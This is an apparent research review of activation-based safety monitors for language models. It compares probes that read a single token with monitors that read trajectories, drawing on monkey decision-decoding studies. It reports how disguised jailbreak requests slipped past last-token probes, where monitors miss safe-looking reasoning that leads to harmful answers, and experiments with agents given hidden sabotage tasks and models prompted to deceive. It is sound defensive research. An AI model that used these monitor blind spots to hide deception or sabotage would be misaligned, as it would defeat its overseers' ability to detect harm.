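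Sometimes, when a blocked target opened late in the wait, the monkey kept to its original plan but took longer to start moving, by a median of 21 milliseconds in one dataset. The decoded choice did not waver on any of these slow trials, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues, who had expected a brief reversal. Apparently the monkey hesitated to carry out its plan but did not change it.

The decoder had learned to separate left from right, and whatever delays a movement need not affect its score. This explanation is plausible because Kaufman, Seely and colleagues later found that the component of motor cortex activity that predicts timing is almost perpendicular to the components that identify the reach. If it is right, following the same score more closely would not have revealed the hesitation, but a second decoder trained on timing might have.

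Although the decoder missed hesitation about whether to move, it did pick up indecision about where to reach. In one dataset, when the monkey had to choose as soon as the maze appeared, its median reaction time was 56 milliseconds longer with two open targets than with one. The slow trials tended to be those in which the decoder first pointed towards the target that the monkey did not take.

### Stopping the stimulus at a chosen reading

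Short delays test readings at random moments, whereas Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, used the reading to choose the moment. Two other monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported whether more of them were moving left or right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder turned the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of spikes into a decision variable (DV), whose sign gave the predicted choice and whose size gave the confidence. The formula that turns a linear probe's score into a probability also applies to the DV, so the predicted choice has a probability of 73% when the DV's size is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

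In the first experiment, the computer stopped the dots when the DV reached a set size between 0.5 and 5, and the monkey had to answer immediately. Over 5,876 trials, the share of choices that matched the prediction differed from the formula's value by an average of 1.7 percentage points in one monkey and 1.9 in the other. This test is more demanding than the AUROC, which measures only how well scores rank cases, because it also checks whether a reading in the middle of a decision gives the right probability for a choice made at that moment.

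The DV helped predict choices beyond what the dots' motion could. The motion alone predicted 74.5% and 71.5% of choices. Adding the average DV for that difficulty and time raised this by 2 to 3 points, and adding the actual DV on the trial raised it by more than 10 further points. The latest DV by itself was within 1 to 2.5 points of the accuracy of all three combined. Accuracy fell when the team used spikes from more than 100 milliseconds back.

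Still, the speed at which the DV was changing had a significant but modest effect on how well it predicted the choice. A larger effect appeared in a second experiment, in which the computer stopped the dots after an apparent change of mind. The computer's rule depended on order, because the DV had to hold one sign for a while, cross zero and then hold the other. On these trials, one monkey's choices departed from the formula by 9.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 on ordinary trials. Peixoto and colleagues infer that the earlier course of the DV also influenced this monkey's decision. The other monkey's choices departed from the formula by only 3.8 points.

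The second experiment detected 2,712 changes of mind. They were more common on hard trials and early in the trial, and they corrected more errors than they caused, as the team expected from earlier studies of behaviour. The decoder had been trained only on final choices, so its training did not build in this pattern. In the Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading*, Peixoto and Verhein say that such changes occur in 5 to 10% of trials, and that an equally controlled analysis of stored recordings would have needed a prohibitive number of trials. Stopping the dots in real time let them prompt the monkey for its choice each time they detected a change.

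The third experiment tested how settled a decision was. When the DV reached a set size, the dots moved slightly more to the left or right for 200 milliseconds. This pulse of motion shifted the DV and the choice less when the DV was already large. For the same DV, the pulse also had less effect later in the trial. The size of the DV therefore indicated how committed the monkey was to its choice, but elapsed time added information that the DV lacked.

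The test shows that a reading is accurate when it is taken, which is most of what a monitor needs. It doesn't show that the recorded neurons make the decision, because the experimenters changed what the monkey saw and didn't manipulate its neurons. Kaufman and colleagues also say that the decision may happen elsewhere and only be reflected in motor cortex. Developers could run a version of the test on a language model by interrupting the model when a probe reaches a set score and making it act immediately.

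### When the direction changes

A fixed decoder works only while the brain keeps representing the choice the same way. Peixoto and colleagues compared decoders trained on a whole phase of the trial with decoders trained anew for every 50 milliseconds. The two kinds did almost equally well while the monkey watched the dots and around the go cue, but the 50-millisecond decoders did better during the reach. A decoder trained on the reach did poorly in the earlier phases.

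Commitment to a choice may bring a similar change. According to *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022), activity in premotor and motor cortex stays within a narrow region while a monkey deliberates, then moves into a roughly perpendicular one when it commits. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) reports a similar rapid shift and finds that evidence arriving after the shift has little effect on the animal's choice. A decoder trained only on deliberation could therefore lose the signal at the moment of commitment, when a warning matters most. A second set of weights for the later phase might solve this. The monitor would then have to identify the current phase, but each reading could still come from a single moment.

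### Decoders with a model of the dynamics

Some decoders do use the path, by including a rule for how the population state changes over time. Much of this work is on brain-machine interfaces, which let a person or animal move a cursor or robotic arm through neural activity alone. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* (Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2015) compares the problem to filming a cannonball at dusk with a poor camera. Tracing the ball frame by frame gives a jagged path, but the estimate improves if you also use the laws of motion.

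Their model has two equations:

s(k) = M s(k−1) + noise

y(k) = C s(k) + noise

Here y(k) is the set of spike counts in the k-th interval of 15 milliseconds, and s(k) is an underlying state of 20 numbers. M is the rule that carries the state forward, and C relates the state to the spikes. A method called the Kalman filter predicts the next state from the last one and then corrects the prediction with the new spikes. For a single number measured directly, the correction is

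estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If the prediction is 10, the reading is 16 and K is 0.5, the estimate is 13. K gets closer to 1 as the readings become more reliable. If a reading gave the state exactly, K would be 1 and the prediction would have no effect on the estimate. This leaves open how much a monitor could gain from such predictions when it reads activations without noise. In the motor cortex recordings, the prediction supplied about 37% of the estimate in one monkey and 49% in the other.

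To test whether the dynamics helped, the team had both monkeys steer a cursor with two decoders. One calculated the cursor's movement from the state estimated using the dynamics, and the other from spike counts smoothed over time, with several smoothing widths. The decoder with dynamics transmitted 31% more information per second than the best smoothed one in one monkey and 83% more in the other, so the gain came from knowing how activity evolves, not just from smoothing. But steering a cursor requires a new velocity estimate every few milliseconds from very few spikes, whereas a monitor usually has to make one prediction about a coming action.

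The benefit of a good model of dynamics also depends on how much of the population the electrodes record. Implanted electrodes detect fewer neurons over time. Kao, Ryu and Shenoy (2017), in *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, imitated this loss by switching off 110 of 192 electrodes in one monkey and 60 of 96 in another. They then compared a decoder that learned its model of the dynamics from the remaining electrodes with one that kept a model learned from the full set more than two years earlier.

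With the remembered rule, the monkeys hit 19.4 and 13.9 targets per minute, compared with 6.0 and 8.0 with the relearned one. In tests on stored recordings, which removed the most informative electrodes first, the remembered rule added little while most electrodes still worked. Its advantage became significant only after at least 90 electrodes were lost in the first monkey and 40 in the second. Both decoders followed the path, so the experiment did not test how a static decoder would have compared. It does show that knowledge of the dynamics can compensate for neurons that the electrodes no longer reach.

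### A model of a single decision

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, applied a model of dynamics to choice itself. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares and touched the matching target when ready. The electrodes yielded only about 16 neurons per session in one monkey and 9 in the other. In the model, all the neurons recorded together depend on one hidden decision variable x, which changes according to

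dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

The variable x behaves like a ball on a landscape Φ. The first term rolls the ball downhill, and the second jostles it at random, with D setting the strength of the noise ξ. The trial ends when the ball reaches the left or right edge, and the edge it reaches represents the choice. Each neuron has its own tuning curve, which gives its firing rate for every value of this internal variable, rather than for every reach direction as before.

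The team fitted the landscape and the tuning curves to the spikes without giving the model the monkey's choices. In most sessions the landscape sloped smoothly from the starting point towards the correct choice, with a single hump on the way to the wrong one, so an error required noise to push the ball over the hump. The tuning curves were bent and differed between neurons. Genkin and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, in other studies, the direction that encodes choice rotates during a trial. A straight-line decoder fitted to successive stretches of a curved path would change direction from one stretch to the next, even though the path stays the same.

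The model also predicted choices. Its median accuracy, averaged equally over left and right choices so that an imbalance could not inflate it, was 89.9% in one monkey and 73.2% in the other. An ordinary logistic decoder did significantly worse, even though it was trained directly on the monkeys' choices. The logistic decoder also used the trajectory, since it received spike counts from 42 overlapping time windows for every neuron, in order. With ten neurons that makes 420 inputs, which is a lot to fit when a session may contain only several hundred trials. The comparison therefore favours a compact model of the trajectory over a less constrained one. Like the studies of reaching, it does not test whether trajectories are more informative than snapshots.

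The model had two further advantages. It used spikes up to the moment the hand moved, while the logistic decoder's input stopped half a second after the checkerboard appeared, so on slower trials the model's input included later and probably more informative activity. It also assumed that the decision had reached one edge or the other by the time of the movement. That assumption is reasonable for stored recordings, but a monitor that has to act before the movement can't use it, because the time of the movement isn't yet known.

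The accuracy also didn't depend on getting the dynamics right. When the team replaced the curved landscape and tuning curves with straight-line approximations, the model described the spikes significantly worse but predicted choices just as well. Pooling a few noisy neurons over time under a simple constraint probably helped. The study did not include a decoder that read only the last few tens of milliseconds before the reach, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain over a good late snapshot.

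## The case for monitors that read trajectories

The studies of monkeys' choices did not compare a trajectory with a good late snapshot. Researchers have made this comparison in language models, and several report that the trajectory does better. They argue that a snapshot monitor can miss signs of harm because it usually reads only at the last token. By then the model may have processed something alarming and gone on to harmless text, or the alarming part may not have appeared yet, because a harmful answer develops only as the model writes it. Some researchers also argue that changes in activations depend less on particular words than the activations themselves do, so a monitor that reads changes should work better on unfamiliar data.

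### Warnings that fade before the last token

Some safety systems run a probe on the activation at the last token of a prompt, before the model writes anything, and start a refusal mechanism only if the probe flags the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on three models, training new probes for two and using an existing one for the third. All three probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and they caught about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda disguised the same requests to get past the models' safety training, detection fell to between 63.6% and 86.9%. Making the probes up to 16 times wider did not reliably help, and for one model it lowered detection from 63.6% to 55.7%.

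Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. The original request could be located in the text of 279 of the 696 disguised prompts that the probes had missed. In all 279, the probe detected the request at the tokens where it appeared but not at the last token. A monitor that kept track of earlier readings would have picked up a warning that the last-token snapshot missed.

However, simply taking the highest score over all tokens did not work, because it flagged not only every disguised request but also every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, these harmless prompts scored 0.229 on average at the last token and 0.998 at their highest-scoring token. The probes were trained only on last tokens, which may be why their scores on other tokens were unreliable.

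Doda's alternative uses the whole path of activations through the user's message. Principal component analysis first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers. A hidden Markov model then describes the path as the output of a process that moves between two unobserved states, each of which tends to produce its own kind of activation. The model consists of the probability of starting in each state, the probability of staying or switching at each new token, and the average and spread of each of the 64 numbers in each state. Doda fitted one model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. The fitting procedure finds the two states that best describe the data, without labels such as "safe" or "unsafe".

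To score a prompt, the method calculates how likely its path is under each model. Take a path of only two tokens, and suppose that the harmful model starts in either state with probability 0.5 and stays in the same state with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the first activation has a likelihood of 0.6 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, and the second a likelihood of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Because nobody observes the states, the calculation adds up every possible route through them:

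| Route | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, then 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.048 |
| State 1, then 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.030 |
| State 2, then 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.002 |
| State 2, then 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 0.100 |

The score compares this total with the one from the harmless model:

score = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

where T is the number of tokens. If the harmless model gives the same path a likelihood of 0.02, the path is five times as likely under the harmful model, and the score is (log 5)/2, or about 0.80. Dividing by T prevents long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda set the threshold for an alarm using only the plain training prompts.

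| Model | Disguised requests caught: probe | Disguised requests caught: path | False positives: probe | False positives: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The path models caught 652 of the 696 disguised requests that the probes missed, and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest. Changing the probes' threshold could not have achieved both, because a lower threshold catches more requests but also produces more false alarms.

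The XSTest prompts are harmless but also undisguised, and Doda did not test harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. The path models could therefore be responding partly to the disguise or its length. Doda lists tests with controlled lengths as future work and describes the method as a diagnostic rather than a detector ready for use.

The other weakness is that the last token may still have carried the warning. At that token, the missed requests differed on average from harmless prompts, but the difference lay mostly outside the 64 dimensions that the probes read. Only 2.4 to 3.5% of it, measured by squared length, lay within them, compared with about 1.6% for a random direction. A last-token probe trained on disguised requests might catch many of them. The path models in Doda's comparison also learned from every token in their training prompts, while the probes learned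 only from the last, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading more tokens. It also doesn't show how much the order of the tokens contributes.

False statements raise a similar problem. Two answers to the same question can differ in the middle and end in the same words. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives an example in which the last tokens of a true and a false answer look almost identical once each activation is reduced to a single number. Its method fits a differential equation to the sequence of activations:

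dz/dt = f(t, z)

Here z is a summary of the text so far, and f is a small neural network that learns how z changes. The equation has the same form as the motor cortex equation without its input term. A second, "controlled" version restores an input by letting each new activation change z as it arrives. A simple classifier then predicts from the path of z whether the statement is true.

The study tested six language models on pairs of true and false statements that differed in only a few words. For statements about companies, the controlled version averaged an AUROC of 72.4%, compared with 62.5% for the best of three existing activation classifiers. For scientific facts, the figures were 73.3% and 63.1%. The version without new input averaged only 66.8% on companies. Much of the benefit therefore came from the later readings rather than from an equation that could predict them. The gains are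 large, but the statements were deliberately chosen to be hard for a classifier that reads the last token.

### The shape of a score curve

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to use seven models' activations during reasoning to predict whether their final answers would be harmful. Across the seven models and four kinds of training data, a last-token probe had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max-pooling. The last-token probe did worse than both pooled probes in all 28 combinations. Other language models, given the reasoning as text, had AUROCs between 66.0% and 87.8%.

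Max-pooling failed in Doda's test but succeeded here, probably because this team trained its probe with max-pooling already in place. The max-pooled probe was also a larger, non-linear network, so the fairer comparison is between the last-token and average-pooled probes, which used the same kind of classifier and still differed by 19 points. An earlier version of the paper reported that average pooling performed close to chance, but the team traced this to a rounding error.

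The training data probably explains part of the gap. Two of the four kinds of training text end with "The above content is", so the probe is trained on a token where the model is about to give a verdict. It is then applied at the end of a stretch of reasoning, where the model is not about to give one. Last-token probes trained this way averaged 70.5% when the training text contained both a prompt and a response, and 53.3% when it contained only a response. Last-token probes trained on the models' own reasoning averaged 85.5%, still about 10 points below max-pooling on the same data.

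These results favour reading many tokens over reading one, but a pooled monitor already does that. The team's case for trajectories rests on a further step, which begins with a score for every token:

u(t) = the maximum of φ(h(i)) over all tokens i up to t

s(t) = w · u(t) + b

The small network φ turns each activation into 256 numbers, and the monitor keeps a separate maximum for each. These maxima never fall as the text goes on, but the score can, because some of the weights in w are negative. For example, with two numbers instead of 256, w = (3, −4) and b = 0, changing u from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.7) lowers s from 2.0 to −0.4, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.40. The full monitor calculates such scores at every second layer up to the top of the monitored model. The first layer it uses is between a quarter of the way and just over halfway up, depending on the model. It then combines the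 scores into one curve.

The team described each curve with 55 features in six groups:

- general statistics, such as the mean, the variance and the last value
- the trend, such as the slope and the largest fall from a peak
- the averages of the first, middle and final thirds
- the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- peaks and sustained stretches, such as the longest run of scores above 0.7
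- landmarks, such as the position of the highest score.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict harmful answers from these features. They compared it with a static probe, the last value of the same curve. That value is the max-pooled score for the whole text, so the baseline was a pooled monitor rather than a single reading. They trained on each of four datasets and tested on each of the four, for all seven models, giving 112 combinations.

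| AUROC of static probe | Combinations | Average gain from curve features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

The curve features helped in all 34 combinations where the static probe was weakest, mostly cases where the test data differed from the probe's training data. When the probes were trained on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested on the Aegis dataset, the static probes averaged 65.9% and the trajectory classifiers 81.6%. Retraining only the classifiers on curves from Aegis raised their average to 89.7%. A developer could therefore adapt a monitor to a new setting by retraining a small classifier instead of a probe with 46 to 86 million parameters.

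The choice of features hardly mattered. A public library of general time-series features did about as well as the team's own features, and slightly better on Aegis for five of the seven models. A neural network that read the curves directly showed a similar pattern in the four models where the team tried it. So the curves contain information that the final score lacks.

Some of the gain may nevertheless come from better labels. The probes learned from texts labelled by content, while the trajectory classifiers learned from labels of what the model went on to do. The team's figures for WildGuardTest, the test set that goes with WildGuardMix, allow a rough check:

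| Monitor | Average AUROC on WildGuardTest |
|---|---|
| Max-pooled probe, content labels | 91.8% |
| Same probe plus trajectory classifier, behaviour labels | 96.4% |
| Max-pooled probe, behaviour labels | 96.0% |

A pooled probe with behaviour labels does almost as well as the trajectory classifier, so the shape of the curve can add little on familiar data. The comparison didn't cover Aegis, where it would be more informative because the gains were larger.

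The 21.7 points also have limited practical meaning. A developer can only tell that a static probe has fallen below 70% by testing it on labelled examples from the new setting, and could use those same examples to retrain the probe. Some of the weakest probes also ranked cases backwards. The one for Gemma 4 12B scored 30.7% on Aegis, so reversing its ranking would have given 69.3%. The trajectory classifier reached 80.2%, but the gain of about 50 points over the original probe overstates how much information the curve added.

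The static probe and the trajectory classifier did about equally well on the 508 cases where safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught 38.4% of these cases and the classifier caught 42.1%, so both missed more than half. The classifier did better in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant.

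The results on timing are more encouraging. Given the prompt and only the first 5% of the reasoning, the trajectory classifiers reached an average AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 94.4% given all of the reasoning. The reasoning in these tests was typically about 600 tokens long, so 5% is about 30 tokens, which would leave time to intervene before the answer.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems. When they trained on six categories of problem and tested on the seventh, curve features added 6.3 points on average. But when they trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, the features brought no improvement for five of the seven models. Mathematical errors were associated with unstable curves, while detecting harmful answers depended mostly on the curve's final value. Because that value is a single score, the gains on harmful answers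 need not come from the order of the scores.

### Changes from layer to layer

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, start from a different complaint about static probes, which is that they latch on to words. A probe for toxic language may learn to detect offensive vocabulary and then flag a text that only quotes it. Their remedy is to discard the activations and keep only the changes between layers:

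d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

This displacement is the sum of what one block's attention layer and MLP add to the residual stream at token t. Damirchi and colleagues argue that a displacement captures what the model is doing with the text, whereas an activation mostly records the text's content.

They first tried speed (the length of a displacement), acceleration (the change in speed from one layer to the next) and curvature (the angle between successive displacements), all borrowed from the physics of motion. Speed was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but no measure worked consistently across datasets, and the results for a second model were even less consistent. Each measure reduces a displacement of thousands of numbers to a single number, which discards its direction.

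The team therefore trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one vector at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. It receives the first token's displacements through all the layers, then the second token's, and so on. A text of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model makes a sequence of 3,200 steps. A linear classifier reads the memory after the last step.

The main test was whether the LSTM could recognise correct answers to kinds of question absent from its training data. The team trained it on one of eight question-answering datasets at a time and tested it on the others, plus a ninth. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM had higher average accuracy on the datasets it was not trained on than a middle-layer linear probe did, for all eight training sets. The difference ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 points and averaged 5.7.

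The LSTM scored 96.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ when trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. Damirchi and colleagues take the transfer results as evidence of a general signature of valid reasoning, but such a signature would not explain why training on a different dataset worked better. A regularity in how the test items were put together might explain the difference.

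For toxic language, the team trained on RealToxicityPrompts and tested on ToxiGen, whose toxic statements avoid obvious keywords. They also trained an LSTM on the raw activations instead of the displacements.

| Model | Linear probe | Path of activations | Path of displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.6% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 75.2% | 81.9% | 82.3% |
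| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |

Both paths beat the linear probe on every model, in one case by 19 points. The choice between activations and displacements mattered much less. Displacements did better on three of the four models, by at most 2.2 points, but activations did better on all four on the dataset used for training. The argument that displacements remove the words is also incomplete, because a token's displacements add up to its last activation minus its first, so an LSTM that receives them all can recover much of what the subtraction was meant to remove.

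The improvement over the linear probe probably comes more from the number of layers and tokens that the LSTM reads. After training on ARC-Challenge, a version that read all tokens at one layer averaged 70.4% on unfamiliar datasets, no better than the linear probe's 70.5%. A version that read only the last token, but at all layers, averaged 73.7%, and the full version averaged 79.3%. When trained on an easier set of science questions, the last-token version came within 0.3 points of the full one. A monitor that reads only the last token can wait until that token and needs no record of earlier ones.

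*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how closely the last token's activation at each layer points along a direction learned to represent harm at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts start near zero in the first eight layers, climb steadily through the middle ones and end at about 0.4 or more. Harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate around zero. The paper reports the same pattern in four model families. The harm signal clearly builds up across layers, but since the two groups end far apart, a snapshot at a late layer should separate them too. A trajectory would be needed only for prompts that reach similar values by different routes.

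### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

A monitor that keeps reading while the model answers can watch the answer develop instead of predicting it from the prompt. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that many disguised requests look harmless at the end of the prompt, but the model's activations drift towards those typical of harmful requests as it answers. The drift took more than 37 tokens to cross the alarm threshold in one older model and crossed it almost at once in another.

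Their monitor first learns two regions of activation space, from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each new token, it measures the distance from the activation to the centre of each region, in units that allow for the region's spread, and subtracts:

risk = distance to harmless region − distance to harmful region

It calculates this at eight layers, takes an average over the last eight tokens that leaves out extreme values, and averages the layers. The result x(t) then updates a running score:

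p(t) = p(t−1) + α × (x(t) − p(t−1))

This has the same form as the correction step of the Kalman filter in brain-machine interfaces, with a fixed α and a prediction that nothing will change. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the model. A language model then reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and decides whether to stop the answer there. If it finds nothing wrong, the score resets and the answer continues.

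An average of about 5% of attacks still succeeded across four open models and 12 types of attack. The system intercepted most attacks 18 to 33 tokens into the answer, though the type it was slowest to catch took 86 tokens on average. It added 5.2 milliseconds per token and raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused by 1.5 percentage points. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, let through about 8% of attacks, but Liu and colleagues had it read only the prompts. The comparison therefore shows the value of reading the answer at all, which a text filter could also do.

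These figures depend on the judge. Without it, the false-positive rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. Dropping the activation monitor and calling the judge every 40 tokens produced no more false alarms than the full system, but it added 750 milliseconds to an average answer instead of 190. The trajectory is therefore useful mainly for choosing when to run the judge, which is more accurate but slower. The team did not report how many attacks the judge would have missed on its own.

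A curve can also help establish whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Concept Walk, which averages the activations within each step of the reasoning and measures how closely the average aligns with a direction for safety, learned from pairs of safe and unsafe requests. The model was Qwen 3 4B, and the requests were for music playlists, some hateful or harmful.

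Li and colleagues inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning and let it continue. In the cases where this changed the final decision, the safety curve shifted and stayed shifted for many steps, while in the others it jumped briefly and returned to its old course. A snapshot taken right after the insertion could look much the same in both cases, and only later readings would distinguish them.

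That is an attractive use for a trajectory, but the evidence is preliminary. The study covers one small model and few cases in which unsafe requests led to a changed decision, and it gives no detection rates. The lasting shift also has a simpler possible explanation. The flawed step leads the model to write different text, and that alone would change its activations. Inserting the same flawed step and then forcing the model to continue with its original text would help to separate the effect of the step from the effect of the new text.

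## The case for single readings and simple pooling

Much of the advantage of trajectory monitors came from reading more tokens, which a monitor can do without using their order. It may even need only one token, because attention copies information forward and a vector late in the text can already summarise what came before. Suppose an agent has deleted a log file and is about to report on its work. The model has to bring that fact to the position where it writes the report, whether it mentions the deletion or lies about it. A monitor that reads the activation there can use the information that attention has already selected.

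Simple readouts also have fewer ways to go wrong. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 weights and a constant, while the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues have 46 to 86 million parameters and so can memorise far more chance patterns in their training data. A linear probe is also easy to audit. Its score is a sum, so a developer can calculate exactly how much each number in the activation contributed.

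Readings of a prompt are also repeatable. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how numbers are rounded. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that with 16-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. Probes trained on prompt activations under one batch size and precision still worked under another. But a curve of readings over an answer can change with batch size because the answer itself can change.

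### Detecting deception at the last token

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had six small models write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations, as in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). They read only the final token, because combining positions made the results worse.

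Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance. Accuracy reached 70 to 80% on ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and exceeded 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Probes were most accurate about two-thirds of the way up the layers. Some of the improvement with model size may reflect how well the models performed the task. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest, although the team also filtered out arguments that ignored the instructions.

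Boxo and colleagues counted the directions that carry the signal by training a probe, removing its direction from every activation, and training a new probe on what remained, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Some of these directions may carry the same signal. If two numbers in the activation both rise when an argument is deceptive, and the first probe relies mainly on one of them, the next probe can use the other, so the procedure counts two directions for one signal. This redundancy doesn't stop a snapshot monitor from working, because it needs only one direction that carries the signal.

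A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the models argued for wrong answers because the prompt told them to. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception.

Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that linear probes pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers even in straightforward cases. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 3.2 points, compared with 10.8 points when the best probe for each kind was chosen in hindsight. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a developer may be able to improve a snapshot monitor considerably by changing its training without changing what it reads.

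### Asking a question before taking the reading

A monitor can also create a good place to read activations by adding a question to the transcript. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this on agents that had a harmless main task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every tool call, the team added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer "No.", a method they took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe scored the activations once with that answer and once with "Yes.", and the difference between the two scores was the reading. When the model processes the question, it can use attention to retrieve relevant information from anywhere in the transcript.

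Four kinds of probe were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contained something the model had reason to believe was false. The first was linear, and the second was a small neural network with hundreds of times as many weights. Both read a single token at the end of the answer. The third pooled several tokens using the averages of their features and the covariances, which measure how features vary together. Neither depends on the order of the tokens. The fourth was a small transformer that could use that order.

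On all the larger models except Kimi K3, all four probes had AUROCs within 5 points of one another in SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios for testing whether monitors catch sabotage. On Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 89%, the larger single-token probe 94%, and the two that read several tokens 98%. Reading several tokens helped there, but the probe that could use the tokens' order did no better than the one that ignored it.

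The probes in that comparison read only the tokens of the final exchange, which in these tests was the added question and its answer, so the result doesn't show whether order matters over a long task. It does support the argument from attention, because none of the probes read the agent's earlier steps directly.

The probes also did well against monitors that read text. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. However, Kimi K3 could not see the agent's reasoning, and the team set each monitor's threshold using the test data, which a developer could not do in advance.

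Reading after the user's message also reduces the effect of typos. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over later tokens. It therefore branches off a copy of the key-value cache and takes the reading at a later position, out of the user's sight. The disturbance is weaker there, and the probe can still separate harmful from harmless inputs. A monitor that looks for sudden movement from token to token would have to learn to ignore the jumps that typos cause.

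False alarms remain a problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 97.9% but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a Gemini agent's transcripts, not the activations of the deceptive agent itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments. On the longer tasks of BashArena, another set of sabotage tests, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down.

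### Pooling a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where a harmful request might come before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code.

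Averaging fails on such prompts. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 and 899,950 harmless ones score −1, the mean is −0.999, almost the same as if the request were not there. The maximum would find the request, but it also gives every harmless token a chance to set off a false alarm. The team compared several alternatives:

- An attention probe takes a weighted mean, with weights that depend on each token's activation.
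- MultiMax has several heads, each with its own scoring rule, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token.
- The rolling probe takes a weighted mean over every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.
- An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, and the monitor keeps its highest value.

The moving average works like the running score in TrajGuard. It starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new token's score. It and the rolling probe depend on order, while the mean, the attention probe and MultiMax do not. The difference is visible with four scores in two arrangements, using stretches of two tokens instead of ten and equal weights:

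| Scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average | Highest two-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 8, 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 0, 0, 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |

Both order-sensitive methods make very limited use of order, giving a higher score when the high readings are next to each other. The rolling probe would give the same result if the sequence were reversed, so it cannot distinguish rising readings from falling ones.

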